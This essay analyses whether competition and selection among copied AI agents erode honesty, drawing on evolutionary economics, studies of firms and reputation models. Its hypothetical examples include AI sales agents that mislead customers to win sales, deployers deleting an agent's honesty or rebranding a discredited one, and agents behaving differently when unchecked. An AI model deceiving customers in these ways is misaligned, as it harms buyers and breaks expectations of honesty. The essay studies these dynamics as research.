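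A language model rewrote the instructions for every new agent, so the transmission term was not zero. In the neutral condition, the agents' accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 38 to 67 percent. This rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but the rewriting may have tended to produce agents that showed more of their working. In another condition, the experimenters charged agents for each token (a small unit of text) they wrote, but not for wrong answers, and replaced bankrupt agents with new ones drawn from the five most profitable. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent, so selection outweighed any improvement from the rewriting.

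Accuracy collapsed even though agents earned as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Agents that wrote less were cheaper, so they multiplied, but they also calculated less accurately (the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82). Selection could reduce honesty in the same indirect way. If agents that admit a product's faults also tend to write longer answers, a deployer who cares only about the cost of text could end up with fewer honest agents.

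Retraining and edited instructions bring back changes in transmission, and these can work for or against honesty. If staff restore honesty in a fraction m of the dishonest copies each cycle, as the filter shop's staff did, and dishonest agents multiply faster by a factor of 1 + s, the honest share settles at

m(1 + s) / s,

or approaches 100 percent if this exceeds 1. With a 5 percent advantage per cycle, restoring 1 percent of dishonest copies each time keeps the honest share at 21 percent. But if the advantage is 5 percent a year and the cycle is a week, restoring the same 1 percent each week removes dishonest agents almost entirely. The time unit therefore affects whether small corrections are enough, as well as how long the decline takes.

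### How variation runs out and returns

Exact copying keeps the thousandth copy of an honest agent as honest as the first, but it also preserves every small advantage of its rivals. If dishonest agents multiply by only 0.1 percent more per cycle, honest ones still fall from 90 to 10 percent of the population in about 4,400 cycles. If behaviour instead changed by several percent each time it was passed on, those changes could easily swamp such a small advantage.

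But selection uses up the variation it needs. The factor p(1 − p) in the replicator equation is largest when the two types are equally common and zero when only one is left. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes that the biologist Ronald Fisher thought of this variation as a reservoir that selection draws on. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* found that in eight of ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, the whole final population descended from a single founder. Those descendants still differed because the language model had rewritten each one's instructions. If they had been exact copies, selection among them would have stopped.

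Selection can stop when all agents are honest or all are dishonest, but a single new fork can restart it. With a 5 percent advantage per cycle, one dishonest fork among 10,000 agents would grow to half the population in about 190 cycles. Deployers do not have to wait for a useful fork to appear by chance. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits and improve by design. A deployer who finds that a fork earns more can also give the fork's instructions to every agent at once, which is adaptation rather than selection.

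A large number of running copies can contain little variation. A million exact copies of three agents contain only three variants, and the copies of each agent share its faults. Hendrycks compares a varied population of AIs to a field sown with different seeds, which a single disease cannot wipe out. A market with a few widely copied agents is more like a field with one or two kinds of seed.

Exact copying makes selection less predictable. Suppose all the honest agents run on one model, and its developer withdraws it because of a security flaw. The honest share falls to zero in a day, and the Price equation shows a large negative covariance between honesty and fitness, even though the flaw had nothing to do with honesty. The dishonest agents could disappear in the same way. With so few independent variants, a few accidents may matter more than a steady 5 percent advantage.

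### Patel on automated firms

The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the idea of exact copying to whole companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines a company in which AIs do all the work, including management. It could make as many copies of its best engineer as it had the computing power to run. It could also copy a successful team, with its particular mix of skills, and put the copies to work on a thousand projects at once.

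Patel thinks the most profound difference between AI firms and human firms would be that AI firms can evolve. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations have not cloned themselves and taken over every market. Branwen answers that corporations vary and undergo selection but cannot replicate themselves because they consist of people. An AI firm could copy its culture and working knowledge along with its staff. Patel is only 25 percent sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

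In terms of the Price equation, Patel and Branwen are claiming that change in transmission is large when human firms try to reproduce, and would be small for AI firms. This is a good reason to expect stronger selection among AI firms, since even a large difference in success has little lasting effect if the offspring do not resemble the parent. (How selection has worked among human firms is a separate question.)

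Even an accurate copy of a successful team will repeat its success only to the extent that the team caused it. The copy does not come with the original team's customers or its early start in a new market. Suppose a quarter of the variation in teams' profits comes from the teams themselves, and the rest from luck and circumstances. If a team earned 40 percent more than average, its copies in other markets should earn only about 10 percent more. Patel himself expects data and intellectual property to become more important to firms once labour is easy to copy. A firm could copy these internally, but its rivals could not.

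Selection among firms might also be slower than the speed of copying suggests. Patel, following Branwen, thinks that planning inside a firm needs profits and losses as an outside check, which he describes as slower than the planning itself. If it takes a year to find out whether a new division can make money, the firm can't run thousands of rounds of selection a year, even if it can copy the division in an hour. The firm would learn faster by running many divisions at once, but only if they differed from one another.

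Another of Patel's predictions would reduce variation. He imagines a central "mega-Sundar", named after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, that absorbs what all its specialised copies learn and directs the firm according to a single vision. If every team soon learns what the others know, the firm may improve faster than it could through selection, but selection has fewer differences to act on. Patel also wonders whether the first fully automated firm might take over the whole economy, which would end selection between firms. He suggests that a firm could instead run an evolutionary process among its own departments, giving more money and computing power to those that perform well. The firm's leaders would then have to keep the departments different and decide what counts as performing well.

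*Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of automated companies, describes such a loss of variation. In some countries nearly all firms use the same management software, and researchers worry that one event could trigger errors everywhere. In such a market, a supplier could introduce a dishonest habit everywhere with a single update, even if the habit would not have outcompeted the alternatives.

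Patel writes about efficiency and does not ask whether automated firms would be honest. Exact copying would preserve an honest firm's habits, since new employees could not weaken them, but it would just as faithfully preserve a habit of misleading customers. He does expect trouble between AI managers, who would know everything about the business, and shareholders, who would know almost nothing. If shareholders invest more in the firms that report the best results, firms that exaggerate their results could multiply alongside those that actually perform better.

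## What selection among firms has done to costly preferences

Human firms cannot copy themselves as Patel's automated firms could, but they compete, grow and fail. Since the 1950s economists have argued about whether this process removes every habit that costs a firm money. They have also measured how one costly preference, employers' prejudice against women, changed when competition increased.

### Profit without the profit motive

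Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that an economist can predict which kinds of firm will become common without knowing what anyone in those firms wants. Managers cannot simply pick the most profitable action, because each action has many possible outcomes and nobody knows which will occur. Firms that make a loss disappear, and those that make a profit survive whether they planned it or made it by accident.

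Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might think them wise. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

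He reasons about businesses in the same way. Suppose wages rise, and every manager tells a survey that he will keep his workforce as it is. Firms that already use little labour now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive. Selection then lowers the average firm's use of labour, even though no firm has adapted.

Alchian thinks real firms are less passive than this, because they copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. He compares this imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Firms often copy poorly, and he counts this as a source of innovation because a firm that fails to copy its rival exactly may stumble on something better.

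His test for survival is positive profit, not maximum profit. A firm can therefore keep a scruple that lowers its profit, as long as competition still leaves it some profit. Suppose two filter sellers each spend 150 on running costs for every 100 conversations and earn 10 per sale before those costs. The honest seller makes 20 sales and a profit of 50, while the dishonest one makes 22 sales and a profit of 70, so both survive. If competition cuts earnings per sale to 7, the honest seller loses 10 while the dishonest one still makes 4.

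Selection also acts only on behaviour that somebody has tried. Alchian distinguishes the probability that a type of behaviour appears from the probability that it then survives. An industry could stay honest for decades because no one has thought of a profitable lie, or because no one has been willing to tell one.

A firm's long survival does not prove that its habits are good for business. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss no longer leads. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would remain after a thousand years. An honest firm that has lasted a century is likewise weak evidence that honesty pays, unless we know how many honest firms started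 out with it.

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman used selection to defend economists' usual assumption that firms maximise profit. Critics had objected that real managers don't. Friedman answered that even a business run on "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot" will prosper and expand if its behaviour happens to match profit maximisation, and will lose resources if it doesn't. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), an introduction to a set of papers on how firms evolve, calls this the extreme form of the argument and Alchian's version much milder. Friedman's version implies that any preference that lowers profit should eventually disappear from a competitive market, while Alchian's implies that it can last as long as the firm can pay for it.

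### Routines that firms copy badly

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his doctoral work, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 1964). He built simple models of an industry under selection to see whether profit-maximisers would take over. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the answer depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

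Selection needs behaviour to persist, just as it needs offspring to resemble their parents. Friedman's "random chance" does not guarantee this. A firm that finds the right price by luck will make money this year, but if it sets its price by luck again next year, the extra money has not made good pricing more common. In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) re-examined Winter's conditions using more recent evolutionary theory and also questioned what it means to call a firm a maximiser.

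Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, attributed the persistence of firms' behavior to *routines*, the regular ways in which a firm sets prices, buys materials or handles complaints. They drew on researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who had observed that staff in large firms rarely calculated the best price or output. Staff mostly followed standard procedures and settled the rest by local negotiation. In the most complex of the book's simulations, profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones shrink while looking for better methods, so the industry changes through both selection and adaptation.

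Routines last, but other firms have trouble copying them. Winter distinguishes the *nominal routine*, the prescribed procedure, from the *true routine*, the pattern people actually repeat. Much of the true routine consists of skills that people cannot put into words, an idea he and Nelson took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Winter also cites an experiment by Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) as strong evidence that people store a well-practised joint routine in procedural memory, which holds skills. A rival could obtain an honest retailer's staff manual and still fail to reproduce its employees' shared sense of what would mislead a customer.

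If rivals cannot copy a profitable routine, it spreads only as fast as the firm that has it can grow. Suppose dishonest firms earn 2 percentage points more on their capital each year than honest firms, and every firm reinvests all it earns. The ratio of dishonest firms' capital to honest firms' capital then takes about 35 years to double. Customers, laws and products are likely to change a lot in that time, and the direction of selection may change with them.

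*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes other reasons why selection among organisations can be slow or fail to favour the best ones. In simulations by Carroll and Harrison, competing populations of organisations took a very long time to stabilise, and a weaker strategy often survived if it had gained enough of a foothold early. Barnett's work suggests that large organisations have institutional advantages that let them survive even when they compete poorly. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, luck carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. The best results then come increasingly from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

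### How much inefficiency firms survive

Firms that make the same product differ widely in efficiency, which they would not do for long if selection among them were quick and thorough. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010), a survey of the evidence, reports that in narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made on average 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured labour, capital and materials. Hsieh and Klenow found average ratios of more than 5 to 1 in China and India.

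These productivity gaps leave a lot of room for costly preferences. If plants' productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a scruple that reduces a typical US plant's output by 5 percent would move it from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Many less productive plants would still be in business. That loss is small compared with the effects of differences in management, equipment, skill and luck.

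The gaps also last. A plant that is ahead of its industry keeps, on average, about 60 to 80 percent of its lead a year later. At that rate, between 8 and 33 percent of the lead would be left after five years. Errors in the data make leads look shorter-lived than they are, but a plant may still resemble its own past less closely than a copied agent resembles its parent.

Selection does operate, however. Syverson reports that more productive plants are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry researchers have studied. But an unproductive plant can still survive for years.

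The size of the gaps is less certain than such precise figures suggest. Productivity is the part of output that measured inputs do not explain, so it includes differences in the quality of workers and machines that the data miss. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared the commonly used, cleaned version of the US Census of Manufactures with plants' original reports, and found substantially more variation in the originals. Even after they removed extreme values, measured allocative efficiency (how well labour and capital end up in the plants that use them best) was about 5 times higher in the cleaned data than in the raw data for 2002 and 2007, and 50 times higher for 2012. Some of the raw variation must be reporting error, but the choice of cleaning method affects the results so much that comparisons between countries call for care.

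Selection acts on profitability, and efficiency is only one way for a plant to be profitable. Most data sets record a plant's revenue rather than the quantity it produced, so a plant can look productive either because it makes more or because it charges more. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) studied industries with separate data on quantities and prices. Efficient plants tended to charge less, so revenue figures understated their efficiency. Technical efficiency and strong demand each helped plants survive, but earlier studies had combined the two and understated their effects.

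Demand affects growth as well as which firms survive. In *Productivity, Profitability and Growth*, Sedlacek and Ignaszak fitted a model in which firms innovate and survive according to their profits to US Census data on firms. They estimate that demand drives 20 percent of aggregate growth.

The distinction matters for honesty because lies usually raise profits by increasing demand. The filter shop's dishonest agent handles as many conversations as the honest one and is no better at the job in a technical sense, but it persuades two more customers in every hundred. Selection on profitability rewards this extra persuasion just as it rewards a real improvement. It can also keep an honest firm with high costs in business if customers like it enough.

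### Becker on prejudiced employers

The closest measured parallel to a costly value is prejudice among employers, which the economist Gary Becker described in his 1957 theory of discrimination as a taste that employers pay for. An employer prejudiced against women acts as if hiring a woman cost more than her wage, so it turns down women who would have earned it more money than the men it hires.

Suppose men earn 100 a day, equally productive women earn 90, and each worker brings in 105. An employer who hires only men makes 5 per worker, while a rival who hires only women makes 15 and can use the extra money to expand or undercut the all-male firm. Becker therefore expected competition to reduce discrimination over the long run.

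The theory also implies that prejudice can stop costing employers money. As unprejudiced employers expand, they bid against each other for women, and women's wages rise. Once these employers have enough jobs for every woman who wants one, women earn 100 as well. An employer who insists on hiring men then pays nothing extra and can stay in business indefinitely. The wage gap depends on the most prejudiced employer that women still need to work for, so it can close while many bigots remain. Other costly values, including those of agents, can likewise become free when the environment changes.

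Black (1999), in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination*, pointed to two changes that exposed US employers to more competition, the growth of international trade in manufacturing and the deregulation of banking. She concluded that both may have helped reduce discrimination against women.

Banking makes a good test because the extra competition came from changes in the law. Until the mid-1970s, regulations limited banks' ability to enter new markets, which protected the profits of the banks already there. States lifted the limits gradually over the next 25 years. In *The Division of Spoils*, Black and Strahan (2001) compared bank employees' pay before and after deregulation. Men's wages fell by about 12 percent and women's by only 3 percent.

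Women's pay therefore rose by about a tenth relative to men's. A woman who had earned 70 for every 100 a man earned would then have earned about 77. Wages fell for both, but the gap narrowed because men's fell more. Banks seem to have been sharing their protected profits mainly with male employees until competition took those profits away.

This fits Becker's theory but doesn't establish the employers' motives. Men may have held the jobs where it was easiest to bargain for a share of the profits, so the managers need not have disliked women. We also can't tell from wages whether the more prejudiced banks shrank or the same banks just stopped paying men extra.

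Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner studied firm survival directly in *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (2014). They followed Austrian start-ups in records that link firms to their employees, and used a low share of women relative to the industry average as a sign of prejudice. Firms that started with very few women closed sooner than firms with a typical share. Those that survived went on to hire more women.

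A low share of women is an imperfect sign of prejudice. A founder who recruits only among old friends might hire few women and also too few people with the right skills, and the firm could fail because of the skills. Still, Becker's theory predicts early closures, and the change among the survivors suggests that market pressure also affects firms that stay open.

In this case competition weakened a preference that most people would want weakened. But Becker's mechanism applies to any costly preference, including admirable ones. An employer who paid more than the going rate out of kindness would be at the same disadvantage as one who paid extra for male staff. The evidence on discrimination therefore gives some support to the argument about honesty, as long as honesty is costly in the market concerned.

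### Does competition make firms less honest?

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), Andrei Shleifer argued that competition can spread unethical conduct even among people who would rather avoid it. His examples include child labour, corruption and the manipulation of company earnings, which people often blame on greed. If some factories cut their costs by employing children, prices fall, and an owner who refuses to do the same has less and less money to cover the higher cost of adult workers.

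Shleifer thought competition was likely to promote ethical conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer people are more willing to pay for such conduct. He did not conclude that societies should restrain competition for the sake of ethics. Its short-term and long-term effects work through different people. A factory owner may face ruin this year, while the wealth that leads voters to ban child labour builds up over decades.

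Hongbin Cai and Qiao Liu tested a related prediction in *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance* (2009). They compared the profits that Chinese industrial firms reported with independent estimates worked out from other figures. A firm that hides income will report less than its estimate. Firms appeared to hide more if they were in more competitive environments or at a disadvantage against their rivals. Weak firms are the most likely to depend on a tax saving to survive.

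Bennett and colleagues studied vehicle emissions tests in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Private garages carry out the tests and drivers pay for them, so a strict garage risks losing customers. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they had failed. This suggests that competition made inspectors more lenient than the law allowed. But garages did not open at random, so places with many of them could also differ in other ways.

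Both field studies concern dishonesty towards a third party. The Chinese firms misled the tax office, and the garages' customers wanted the false certificates. In the filter shop, the customer is the victim. More competition gives drivers a wider choice of lenient garages, but it also lets a cheated shopper go elsewhere. The field studies make it plausible that competition harms honesty when the buyer gains from the lie, but they provide much less evidence about lies told to the buyer.

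Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of unmeasured differences, but their results had been inconsistent. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber and colleagues therefore asked many research teams to design their own experiments on the question, and randomly assigned participants to 45 of the designs. In the pooled results, competition made behaviour slightly less moral on average. The effect varied considerably between designs, so a single experiment would have been a poor guide.

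An experiment of this kind measures how people respond to pressure. It does not measure selection, because it is short and the participants who behave badly do not multiply. A small average effect in the laboratory could mean that fears about competition are exaggerated. Selection could still have a large effect over many rounds if the few people who cheat most also gain the most business, or it could have no effect if cheaters in real markets lose their customers.

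### Firms that close and firms that change

The evidence on discrimination includes both firms closing and firms changing their conduct, while the evidence on honesty is almost entirely about changes in conduct. For example, a garage that passes more cars at inspection after a rival opens across the road may still have the same owner. None of the honesty studies described here shows that honest firms went out of business and dishonest ones took their place.

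A survey of garages that are currently open cannot show whether strict garages became lenient or closed and lost their customers to lenient rivals. An average lying rate has the same limitation. Researchers have to follow individual firms to tell the two apart.

The distinction matters in practice because routines are hard to rebuild. A garage that became lenient under pressure probably still employs people who know how to test properly, so better enforcement could make it strict again. When a strict garage closes, its staff leave for other jobs, and a new owner can't recreate their shared habits from the manual.

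A firm that uses AI agents can change its conduct by selecting among them, as in the filter shop. Evidence that firms change their conduct is therefore relevant to selection among agents. For example, the pressure that apparently made Chinese firms hide income could select against honest accounting agents even if no firm closed.

### What exact copying would change

Selection among firms is slow partly because people are hard to copy. An exact copy of an AI agent reproduces what Winter calls the true routine as well as the nominal one, including skills nobody could write down. A retailer with a profitable sales agent can expand without recruiting and training staff. Its rivals may not have access to its private instructions, but if they rent the same model from the same developer, they start with most of the same skills.

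Agents are also much easier to compare than firms. No one can run two human firms that differ only in their honesty, so the cost of an honest policy is usually hard to separate from the effects of other differences between firms. The filter shop's owner can assign customers to the two agents at random. About 6,500 conversations with each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 20 and 22 sales per 100, by the usual statistical standard. A shop with a thousand conversations a day would need about two weeks. The difficulty of comparing firms lets many inefficient plants survive, but it would protect an honest agent for far less time, at least where the gains from lying show up quickly in sales.

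Exact copying could help honesty spread. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* notes that a harmful trait can spread by "hitchhiking" on a useful one when the two occur together. Honesty that loses an agent some sales can spread the same way. If the most capable sales agent available is also honest, owners who copy it for its skill will copy its honesty too. The effect lasts only until someone makes a fork that keeps the skill and drops the honesty, which may be difficult if training has tied the two together.

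Other frictions would remain. Rivals who copy a firm's agent do not get its customers, so a firm with strong demand could still afford an honest agent that costs it some sales. Large firms would keep whatever institutional protection they have. On Alchian's account, a firm would still need only positive profit to survive, so its owner could spend some of that profit on a scruple. Black and Strahan's results suggest that competition could end this freedom. US banks seem to have paid for an expensive preference while regulation protected their profits, and to have paid much less for it once competitors arrived.

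Firms would still have to work out which agents earned their profits. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) points out that markets give profits and losses to firms, while the individuals inside them are rewarded mostly through the firm's accounting system and incentives. The same would be true of agents, and the accounts could be wrong. Suppose the filter shop credits each sale to the agent that closed it but charges refunds to a general returns budget. If three of the dishonest agent's 22 customers return their filters and none of the honest agent's 20 do, the honest agent is worth more to the shop. The owner will still run more copies of the dishonest one, because the sales report puts it ahead by 22 to 20.

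## When honesty pays: reputation and recognition among copies

Premise 4 of the argument against honesty holds that nothing makes up for the sales an honest agent loses. Repeat business is the most obvious thing that might, since customers who discover a lie can go elsewhere. Copying can make the pressure to be honest much stronger, because thousands of agents may share one reputation. But buyers can only reward honesty this way if they can tell one seller from another.

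### Buyers who cannot tell

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) worked out what happens when buyers cannot judge quality. In his used-car example, owners know how good their cars are, but buyers see only the price. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car could be sold at a price that suits both. At any price p, however, owners offer only the cars worth less than p to them. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer. Buyers therefore won't pay p, whatever p is, and no cars are sold.

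Akerlof argues that dishonest dealings tend to drive out honest ones, so the losses include the honest trade that never takes place as well as what the victims lose. Buyers judge by average quality, so the reward for a good product goes mostly to sellers as a group.

Suppose research agents sell reports to clients who cannot tell careful reports from careless ones. A careful report is worth 100 to the client and costs 70 to produce, and a careless one is worth 20 and costs 10. If a share h of the reports are careful, clients will pay up to 20 + 80h, which covers the cost of a careful report only while h is at least 62.5 percent. Above that level, both kinds sell for the same price and careless agents earn 60 more on each report, so their owners run more of them and h falls. Once h drops below 62.5 percent, careful agents lose money on every report and their owners withdraw the agents. Honest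 agents in the filter shop dwindled gradually, but here the decline ends in a collapse, even though clients would pay up to 100 for a report they knew was careful.

A few sellers who refuse to lie may not be enough to restore trade in such a market. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, find that honest sellers make trade more likely only if goods are traceable enough to prevent arbitrage. For example, someone could buy an honestly described lemon and resell it as a good car.

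Akerlof lists several institutions that help, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying that brand again. He notes that American restaurant chains are mostly on highways between cities, where most customers are from elsewhere and a familiar name is the best information they have.

### What a liar stands to lose

A brand keeps its owner honest only if losing it would cost more than the lie brings in. Let G be the one-off gain from lying, q the chance that customers find out, and L the value of the future business they would take away. Honesty pays when

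G < qL.

Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) analysed the case in which every customer hears about a cheat by the next period, so q is 1. The managers in its model care only about wealth and place no value on honesty. If an honest seller earns a profit of π per period and the interest rate per period is r, then L is π/r. At an interest rate of 5 percent, cheating pays only if one period of it earns more than 21 times the honest profit.

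Reputation keeps sellers honest only if honesty earns them a profit they could lose. Klein and Leffler show that at the perfectly competitive price, which just covers the cost of a good product, sellers always cheat. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality, which they can check before buying. A higher price solves the problem by giving honest sellers a continuing profit that they would lose if caught cheating. Unrecoverable spending, such as advertising a brand name, helps in a similar way. Carl Shapiro's 1983 model explains how sellers come to earn this higher price. They first sell good products cheaply, while buyers are still learning about them, and the later premium repays that investment.

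Competition makes a scruple against lying harder for an owner to afford, and it also weakens the threat of lost business that might have replaced the scruple. Suppose the filter seller's running costs of 150 cover a month. At earnings of 10 per sale, a month of lying adds 20 to the honest profit of 50. With interest at 1 percent a month, the future business is worth 5,000, so a 0.4 percent chance of losing it is enough to deter the lie. If rivals push earnings down to 7.55 per sale, the honest profit falls to 1 and the future business is worth only 100, while a month of lying still adds about 15. The chance of discovery then has to exceed 15 percent to deter the lie.

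The condition can fail for other reasons. Customers may never learn that a claim was false, or may prefer the lie, as people who enjoy flattery do. New customers may arrive who have not heard about the old lies, and Klein and Leffler note that this raises the premium needed. A deployer about to retire an agent has little future business to protect, unless the agent's successor will trade under the same name.

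### Five thousand copies with one name

Suppose an agent gains 10 from each lie, each lie has a 0.1 percent chance of being discovered, and an agent whose reputation is ruined by discovery loses 100 per copy. For an agent running as a single copy, the expected loss from a lie is 0.1 and the gain is 10, so lying is in its interest.

Now suppose 5,000 copies share a name, and one discovery discredits them all. If each tells a single lie, the chance that at least one comes to light is

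1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993.

The lies bring in 50,000, but the expected loss is about 497,000, so lying costs the lineage a net amount of about 89 per copy. On these figures, a policy of lying stops paying once about 106 copies share the name.

Lying is a bad policy for the copies partly because the chance of detection is high, but also because every lie puts all 5,000 reputations at stake. A lone agent that told 5,000 lies would almost certainly get caught too, but it would collect about 9,900 on average before that happened and then lose only 100.

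Sharing a name also helps buyers learn faster whether the copies are honest. If customers check 3,000 statements and find none false, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a thousand is a lie. A single copy might take months to build that record, while 5,000 copies could build it in a day. The record is weaker evidence about an agent that behaves differently when nobody is checking.

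This assumes that whoever decides whether to lie bears the whole loss, but often many deployers will rent the same agent. If one of them runs n of the copies and the others are honest, an extra lie costs that deployer an expected 0.001 × 100 × n, or 0.1n. For any deployer with fewer than 100 copies, that is less than the gain of 10. A hundred deployers with 50 copies each would all find lying profitable, and together they would almost certainly destroy their shared reputation. Klein and Leffler make the same point about firms whose products customers cannot tell apart, where one firm's poor quality costs the whole industry future sales. A developer that earns money on every copy has the strongest reason to police deployers.

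Lying can also be hard to stop once it is common. If 4,999 copies are already lying, discovery is nearly certain, so one more lie adds only about 3.4 to the lineage's expected loss. An owner who corrects one copy at a time will see no benefit from the first corrections, even though correcting every copy would bring a large benefit.

### Returning under a new name

Klein and Leffler assume, in a footnote, that a seller caught cheating cannot start again in the same industry under another name. This is a large assumption for software, because a deployer can fork the discredited agent, change its name and perhaps its manner of speaking, and redeploy it the same day.

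Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the early internet. In their model, each player plays a prisoner's dilemma with a random partner each round. Both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they cheat, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 while the victim loses 1. A public record shows what each name has done. When names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by cheating only those who wrongly cheated in the previous round. When new names are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer.

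Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, the newcomers put up with it, and a cheat therefore has something to lose by starting again. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement does substantially better. If a share α of the players leaves each round and new ones replace them, the best achievable average payoff is about

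1 − α / (2 − α),

compared with 1 under permanent names. With a tenth of the players replaced each round this is about 0.95, and with a fifth it is 0.89. They also consider harsher conventions, such as ending all cooperation after the first betrayal, but one slip or one malicious player then ruins the market for everyone.

In the example of the 5,000 copies, the owner can now avoid the loss of 100 per copy from discovery by abandoning the name and paying the dues on a new one. Suppose the dues are 5 per copy, in the form of lower prices while customers are wary. The lies then bring in 50,000 against an expected cost of about 25,000, so lying is profitable again. To deter it, the dues have to exceed about 10 per copy. Honest newcomers have to pay them too, since nobody can distinguish a new honest agent from an old liar with a new name. As a result, an established agent of mediocre honesty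 may keep its customers when a more honest one enters the market.

Friedman and Resnick look for ways around this. An entry fee replaces the dues with money, but a fee large enough to deter rich players keeps poor ones out. They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, where a trusted intermediary issues each person one name per market and cryptography prevents even the intermediary from knowing which name belongs to whom. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the deployer or developer, because one person can create any number of forks. Registration schemes and bonds would rest on the same idea.

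The seller or agent behind a good name can also change. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Steven Tadelis in which skilled sellers sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a name a weaker signal but not a worthless one. Even without selling its name, a deployer can build a reputation with an honest agent and then quietly delete the honesty line.

### A conscience that others can see

Reputation does not protect against a lie that has no chance of discovery. Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that a conscience can benefit its owner even then. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but people who are known to blush have an advantage in deals that require trust. Frank has in mind deals in which people must commit to something they will later have reason to avoid. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within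 Reason*, summarises Frank's later book *Passions Within Reason* as arguing that guilt holds people back when they would gain by cheating, and that anger makes them punish a cheat even at a loss to themselves.

How well must others recognise the conscience? Take Friedman and Resnick's payoffs, and let a share x of agents be trustworthy. They cooperate only with agents they judge to be trustworthy too, and all the others always cheat. Trustworthy agents recognise each other with probability a and mistake a cheat for one of their own with probability b. Their average payoff is xa − (1 − x)b, while cheats average 2bx, so trustworthiness spreads when

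x(a − b) > b.

If honest agents recognise each other with probability a = 0.9 and mistake a cheat for an honest agent with probability b = 0.1, honesty spreads once more than an eighth of agents are honest. If they never mistake a cheat for an honest agent, honesty spreads from any starting share, even if they rarely recognise each other. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, it never spreads.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied a much more general model, in which people act on their preferences but how fast each preference spreads depends on the real payoffs. If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in this prisoner's dilemma means that people cooperate. A stable outcome when nobody can see them must be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody would earn more by acting differently, and here that means mutual cheating. Even a small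 chance of seeing another person's preferences can destabilise an inefficient outcome. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that this effect depends on the rare signal revealing preferences fully. When the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (one where any change of action would make a player worse off) stays stable, however often people receive the signal.

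An occasional inspection that exposed an agent's dispositions could do more for honesty than a vague impression in every conversation. Impressions are especially weak evidence about AI agents because anyone can instruct a fork to sound sincere, whereas a human blush is useful evidence because it is hard to fake.

Being visible also favours traits other than honesty. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) show that in almost every game, a player benefits from some departure from purely maximising its payoff, because the departure changes how opponents behave. A reputation for spite could be as useful as one for honesty. An agent that everyone knows will retaliate, however much it loses by doing so, may get better terms from its suppliers.

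Recognition also would not necessarily eliminate dishonest agents. Frank's account in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* is meant to explain why honest and dishonest people live side by side. Dishonest people do badly if they can cheat only each other, but a few can do well among trusting neighbours, as in the filter market when most sellers were honest.

### Agents that can read each other

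Software might reveal honesty more reliably than a blush does, because one program can read another. In Moshe Tennenholtz's idea of *program equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that chooses whether to cooperate or cheat, and each program can read the other's text. Consider a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate and get 1 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program cheats, and the player who switched gets 0 at best. Neither player therefore gains by switching, even if they meet only once and have no reputation to lose.

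This program is fragile, since one extra space in the other program's text makes it cheat. A cleverer program could analyse what the other program does. But readable programs don't guarantee that cooperative agents will win. The agents in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* also played by submitting programs, and plain payoff-maximisers still gained ground.

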